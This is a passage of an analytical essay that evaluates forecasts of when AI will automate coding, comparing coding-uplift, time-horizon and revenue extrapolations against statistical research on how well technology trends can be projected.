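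Such a small correction can look like a long delay. If the part of the speed-up above 1x starts at 0.05 instead of 0.1, it stays one doubling behind the prediction even if it grows at the predicted rate. Someone comparing only the later values could mistake a wrong starting point for slow growth.

The timelines model assumed that time horizons would double every 4.5 months, and the results in 2025 were mixed. GPT-5, released in August, reached 26 minutes at 80% success. That implies a doubling time of about seven months if measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February. If measured from the timelines model's publication in April, the doubling time is about five months, which is much closer to the assumption. Claude Opus 4.5 did better on the 50% horizon, which the timelines model did not use.

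The scenario's overall pace has held up better than its predicted uplift. In its August 2026 *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project judged that events were moving about 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. At 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, it would arrive between about May 2027 and January 2028. This estimate assumes that the ratio holds for the rest of the scenario, which predicts much sharper acceleration than in its first 18 months.

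The group's forecasts have also moved back towards the original dates. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding was 2028 when the scenario appeared, 2030 in December 2025 and mid-2028 by April 2026, although the exact milestone changed. In the scenario, an AI that matches the best human researchers arrives in August 2027, and the group's latest forecast again puts a similar milestone in 2027. If that forecast proves right, it will not confirm the published speed-up curve, because AI research would have reached the milestone with much less speed-up from AI than the code assumed. Some other part of the model must then have been too pessimistic.

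## Judging whether the extrapolation is justified

Whether a forecaster has good grounds for extending the uplift curve depends on the evidence available beforehand. The eventual arrival of an Automated Coder won't settle this, because a forecaster can get the date right for the wrong reasons. The AI Futures Project regards steady exponential growth as a reasonable default for many measures of AI, and forecasters can test that default against the history of other technologies.

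### How well technology trends extrapolate

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered yearly costs for 62 technologies, from transistors to beer, and used them to test six forecasting formulas. They fitted each formula to the data up to a past date and compared its forecast with the actual costs after that date. The general form of Moore's law, in which costs fall exponentially over time, did almost as well as the best formula. Exponential trends therefore have a good record well beyond computing.

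The errors grow the further ahead one forecasts, though. Using data on home solar electricity up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues expected their forecast to be off by a factor of about two for 2020 and about five for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived a formula for this growth in error. They assume that the logarithm of a technology's cost changes each year by a constant trend plus a random shock, and that the shocks accumulate. If a forecaster estimates the trend from *m* yearly changes and looks *τ* years ahead, the expected squared error is:

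*K*² · (*m* − 1)/(*m* − 3) · (*τ* + *τ*²/*m*)

*K* is the typical size of a yearly shock, estimated from the same data. The *τ* term in the last bracket comes from future shocks, which would cause errors even if the forecaster knew the trend perfectly. The *τ*²/*m* term comes from misjudging the trend, and it shrinks as the record gets longer. The fraction in front allows for estimating *K* from few observations. The table gives the square root of the result, in multiples of *K*.

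| Yearly changes in the record | 1 year ahead | 4 years ahead | 8 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| 8 | 1.3 | 2.9 | 4.7 |
| 16 | 1.1 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| 33 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 3.3 |

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula on more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew much as the formula predicts as forecasts looked further ahead, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because years of fast progress tended to cluster, as did slow years. Even after solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year for 33 years, the method gave a 5% chance that they would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

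By these standards, looking 21 months ahead from about two years of data is not reckless. Farmer and Lafond often forecast much further ahead, up to 20 years from six years of data. But uplift has few comparable measurements. Anthropic's staff surveys gave 1.25x, 2x, 2x and 4x, which is only three changes, so *m* is 3. The formula then divides by zero, and the expected squared error is infinite.

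If the four surveys are treated as comparable and evenly spaced, the same random-walk model still gives an 80% range for the doubling time of uplift minus one, from about one month to more than four years. Kokotajlo's five months is well inside that range, but so are values that would put the Automated Coder in the 2040s. The exponential default has much better support in METR's time-horizon data, which goes back to models from 2019.

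Uplift may also be harder to forecast than most of these technologies because it grows so fast. Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improved faster also had larger random shocks. The cost of DNA sequencing, the fastest-improving technology in their data, halved about every ten months, while in Kokotajlo's forecast, uplift minus one doubles every five months. If the pattern holds at that speed, random shocks would typically move his date by about a year in either direction, even if he had the trend exactly right.

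The databases also leave out many trends that forecasters might have tried to extend. Nagy and colleagues required at least ten years of data. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically clear improvement, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. Their results therefore concern trends that had already lasted for some time. The uplift record would have been too short to include.

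It is also hard to find a unit that keeps its meaning over time. A kilowatt-hour of electricity is the same in every decade, but Farmer and Lafond point out that televisions have improved so much that their prices are hard to compare. Uplift is closer to the television case, because researchers do different work with AI each year and Anthropic has changed both the size of its surveys and how it chooses respondents.

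### Three methods that give similar dates

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive, using coding uplift, time horizon and revenue separately, and got similar dates from all three. Kokotajlo, who had guessed the inputs before seeing the results, said the answers were basically the same and became somewhat more confident in them.

The revenue method links the leading AI company's revenue to its models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points, and the index has been rising by about 15 points a year. The group expects revenue growth to slow soon, so its median estimate of the current rate is five- to sevenfold a year. The group then guesses what the leading company's revenue will be when it first has an Automated Coder.

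That last guess has a large effect. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) cites reports that Anthropic's revenue reached an annual rate of $65 billion by the end of July 2026. If it grew sixfold a year, it would pass $300 billion in June 2027, $1 trillion in February 2028 and $3 trillion in September 2028. The definition of an Automated Coder gives no reason to choose one of these amounts over another. The AI Futures Project itself objected in its December 2025 update that revenue trends change all the time and that nobody knew what level of revenue would indicate human-level AI.

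Revenue can also grow without AI getting closer to replacing engineers. You and Bye separate growth due to better models from growth due to more customers adopting existing ones, and expect revenue to keep rising for a while even if models stopped improving. They calculate that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic tripled in 2024, grew almost fivefold in 2025, and was growing 7.5-fold a year by August 2026. Coding agents may have caused a temporary surge, as ChatGPT did in 2023, when OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold, followed by threefold growth the next year. You and Bye already see a possible slowdown in 2026, though the dates and amounts are too uncertain to confirm it.

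Readers of the AI Futures Project's update also raised the opposite problem. If several companies have similar models, competition could hold down prices and revenue while capability keeps rising.

Agreement between methods is most valuable when each could go wrong separately, but these three share many assumptions. In the group's full simulation, time horizon, revenue and uplift are different ways of estimating how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. The simulation then uses the same assumptions about computing power, staff and the pace of research to estimate when AI will become that capable. If effective compute grows more slowly than expected, all three dates move later.

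Suppose three methods each estimate a date with a typical error of 18 months. If the errors were independent, the average of the three dates would have a typical error of about 10 months. If each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.8, that error would be about 17 months, so using three methods would be barely more accurate than using one.

There is a close parallel in technology forecasting, where Wright's law predicts costs from the total amount produced so far and Moore's law predicts them from the date alone. Nagy and colleagues found that production usually grows exponentially, which makes the two laws nearly equivalent. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law made a large error, the other usually made a similar error in the same direction, so checking a forecast against both would have given little protection.

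The same three people also chose the inputs for all the methods, and the group admits that they may have been biased towards their existing views. Kokotajlo sees further support in the scenario *AI 2027*. If events continue at 75% of its pace, the Automated Coder arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% it arrives in early 2028. But he helped write the scenario, and the figure for overall pace averages very different measures. According to a comment on the blog Second Thoughts, the group's earlier grading put overall progress at about 65% of the predicted pace but AI's speed-up of software research at only 17% of the prediction. A good match on the average is therefore weak evidence about the part that the uplift method extrapolates.

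The agreement between the forecasts rules out some mistakes. If extrapolating time horizon had given 2028 and extrapolating revenue had given 2045, at least one of the conversions from these measures to an Automated Coder would have been badly wrong. But the forecasts could agree and still be wrong if growth in computing power slows, which would affect capability itself, or if all three forecasters share a mistaken belief.

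### Whether 20x can be defended

The AI Futures Project gives uplift the most weight partly because its endpoint is clearer. Kokotajlo's 20x comes from the group's simulation, adjusted downward, but it can be checked more directly against the definition of the Automated Coder, which a company reaches when it would do as well with AI and no engineers as with engineers and no AI.

Suppose AI does most coding work almost instantly but is weak at the remaining 5%. If people do that 5%, the job takes a twentieth of the original time, so uplift is 20x. Without people, AI has to do the 5% itself. If it does so at a twentieth of human speed, the whole job takes as long as it would have taken people without AI. At that point the company has an Automated Coder, and uplift with people still present is 20x.

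The endpoint in this simple case is 1 divided by the share of work at which AI is weak. A share of 3% gives about 33x, 10% gives 10x, and 50% gives 2x. Choosing 20x therefore means assuming that AI will be far better than people at about 95% of coding but still weak at the rest. That seems reasonable given how uneven AI's abilities are today, but nobody has measured the share.

The forecast date is not very sensitive to the choice of endpoint, because endpoints from 10x to 50x span only 2.4 doublings of uplift minus one. The range that Kokotajlo considered for time horizon, from one month to 100 years, spans about ten. The argument that uplift has a clearer endpoint than time horizon is therefore sound, provided that uplift grows exponentially until it reaches the endpoint. If growth levels off at 15x, uplift will pass a 10x endpoint but never reach one of 50x, so the choice of endpoint determines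 whether there is a forecast date.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's update suggested looking more directly for AI that works without programmers. Researchers could check how much coding experience employees had at small companies that have shipped software. They could also check whether hiring people who can't code increases the amount of code a company produces, and whether that effect is growing. This evidence would bear on the milestone itself, but it would be hard to separate from the help AI gives these employees with other work.

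### Kwa and Lifland on checking the curve

In February 2026, six months before the AI Futures Project adopted the uplift method, Kwa and Lifland debated how far uplift could narrow a forecast. Kwa argued against dates as late as 2049, relying on the automated share rising from at most 20% at the start of 2025 to 37.5% a year later.

Neither figure was measured, and the extrapolation depends heavily on the earlier one. The next table shows this by varying the earlier figure, keeping 37.5% for January 2026, and extending each slope to 99% automation.

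| Assumed automation, January 2025 | Equivalent parallel uplift | Logits a year | 99% automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11x | 1.69 | early 2029 |
| 20% | 1.25x | 0.88 | late 2031 |
| 30% | 1.43x | 0.34 | early 2041 |

Kwa thought that AI could have automated at most 20% by early 2025, which would exclude the last row. But METR's survey respondents later recalled an uplift of 1.3x for March 2025, equivalent to about 23%. METR's first trial measured a slowdown, which doesn't correspond to any automation share.

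Lifland considered the evidence on uplift very thin. He also questioned whether the automated share follows a logistic curve and whether Kwa had converted that share to uplift correctly. He could accept that uplift might give a range of dates as narrow as time horizon does, or slightly narrower, but doubted it could be much narrower. Kwa answered that a more elaborate formula would not help, because it would still assume a logistic curve that nobody could measure any better.

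They agreed that the field needed better data. After discussion, they also agreed that by the end of 2026 forecasting directly from uplift could plausibly work better than forecasting from time horizon, though they may have differed on how likely that was. Kwa still gave later dates some weight. His remaining doubt was whether AI would automate the later parts of research as easily as the early parts.

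The usual test would be to run the model on older data and see whether it predicts what followed. Kwa thought this was probably not feasible, because the model is mainly about the effects of automating research, and AI automated very little research before 2025. Older data can test assumptions about computing power or algorithms, but it shows little about how automation spreads through research work.

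Some of the missing evidence has since been published, including METR's survey, the results of its second trial and Epoch AI's study of the Codex repository. These studies make it more credible that uplift has grown, but they show much less about the shape of that growth because their methods differ.

### An exponential or the start of a logistic

Waiting for a few more measurements may not settle the shape either. Early on, a logistic curve almost matches an exponential one, and the gap between them has a simple form. If *y* is the current value of the logistic and *K* is now its ceiling, then:

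logistic = exponential · (1 − *y*/*K*)

When the logistic curve has reached 5% of its ceiling, it is 5% below the exponential it originally followed. A forecaster would need measurements with errors well below 5% to detect the ceiling at that stage.

This is even harder in practice, because the forecaster doesn't know the original exponential and fits one to the recent data. Suppose that today uplift is 2x and uplift minus one is growing at a rate that would double it in five months. The next table compares an exponential and a logistic that both match today's value and growth rate, where the logistic levels off at an uplift of 10x.

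| Months from today | Exponential | Logistic with a 10x ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 1.25x | 1.23x |
| −5 | 1.50x | 1.49x |
| 0 | 2x | 2x |
| 5 | 3x | 2.9x |
| 10 | 5x | 4.4x |
| 15 | 9x | 6.1x |
| 20 | 17x | 7.6x |

Over the previous ten months the curves differ by at most 0.02x, whereas Greenblatt's and Kokotajlo's estimates of present uplift differ by 0.3x. Even ten months from now, when the curves give 4.4x and 5x, surveys could easily be too imprecise to tell them apart. The difference becomes obvious after about 15 months, only six months before the date that Kokotajlo's inputs give for the Automated Coder. On the logistic curve, uplift never reaches his 20x.

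More frequent surveys would reduce random error, but a bias that changes over time could still hide a slowdown. If staff exaggerated more each year, the gains they reported could keep rising exponentially while the real gains levelled off.

Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake of looking too eagerly for a ceiling. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models, the latest from November 2025. The best-fitting curve passed its midpoint on 6 June 2025, which would mean growth had already begun to slow. Its average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

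That comparison favours the logistic. METR fitted the logarithm of the horizon, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for a weak model and a strong one. Ge and colleagues fitted the horizon itself and scored both curves on that scale, where a few recent models with long horizons almost entirely determine the fit and the scores. Their curve also has an extra parameter. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested the curve only on the data used to fit it. They say they aimed to show that a plateau was plausible, and they consider continued exponential growth plausible too.

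Later models allow a simple test of the June 2025 midpoint. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, so it can at most double after that. In METR's January 2026 table, GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of about 3.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months later, reached about 12 hours, more than three times as long. METR then estimated Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. Estimates this high are imprecise because METR has few tasks of that length, but they are clear evidence against a June 2025 midpoint. They also exceed METR's original exponential trend, since a seven-month doubling time would have given about 6.5 hours by February 2026.

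Ge and colleagues also propose a more complicated curve, which these results do not refute. It multiplies the ability of a basic language model by the gain from training it to reason step by step, and each part follows its own logistic curve. The basic part passed its midpoint in November 2024, and the reasoning part was projected to pass its own in June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so results from earlier models can't distinguish the two. Results from later models might, but METR's data are least reliable where the curves separate, because METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

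This model rests on a mathematical result that also applies to uplift. Ge and colleagues prove that if several technologies multiply each other's effects and each follows a logistic curve, total growth can look roughly exponential until the last one passes its midpoint. Coding uplift may have grown this way, first from better autocomplete, then from agents that edit and test code on their own. If so, whether it keeps growing depends on whether another advance is coming, which can't be determined from past uplift figures.

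The failure of the simple logistic doesn't prove that the exponential is right for time horizon or uplift, but it does show that a ceiling estimated from early data can turn out to be wrong within months. A forecaster who expects uplift to level off needs a specific reason, such as work that AI cannot do or a shortage of computing power for experiments, and one who expects steady doubling needs a reason to think those limits are far away.

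### Questions to ask of any such forecast

- Did the same kind of people answer the same question each time? If not, some of the growth may come from the change in respondents or wording.
- How many comparable measurements are there? With four or fewer, the spread between them says very little about the likely error.
- How far does the date move if the earliest measurement is wrong by a plausible amount? For uplift this should be at least 0.1x in either direction.
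- What date does a curve with a ceiling give, if it has the same present value and growth rate? A forecaster who rejects that curve should be able to explain why without pointing to the fit.
- If several methods agree, which inputs do they share, and did different people choose them?
- Does the endpoint follow from the definition of the milestone, and has anyone looked for signs of the milestone itself?
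- Which result, by which date, would count against the forecast? Kokotajlo's inputs imply a coding uplift of about 3x in mid-January 2027 and 5x in mid-June.
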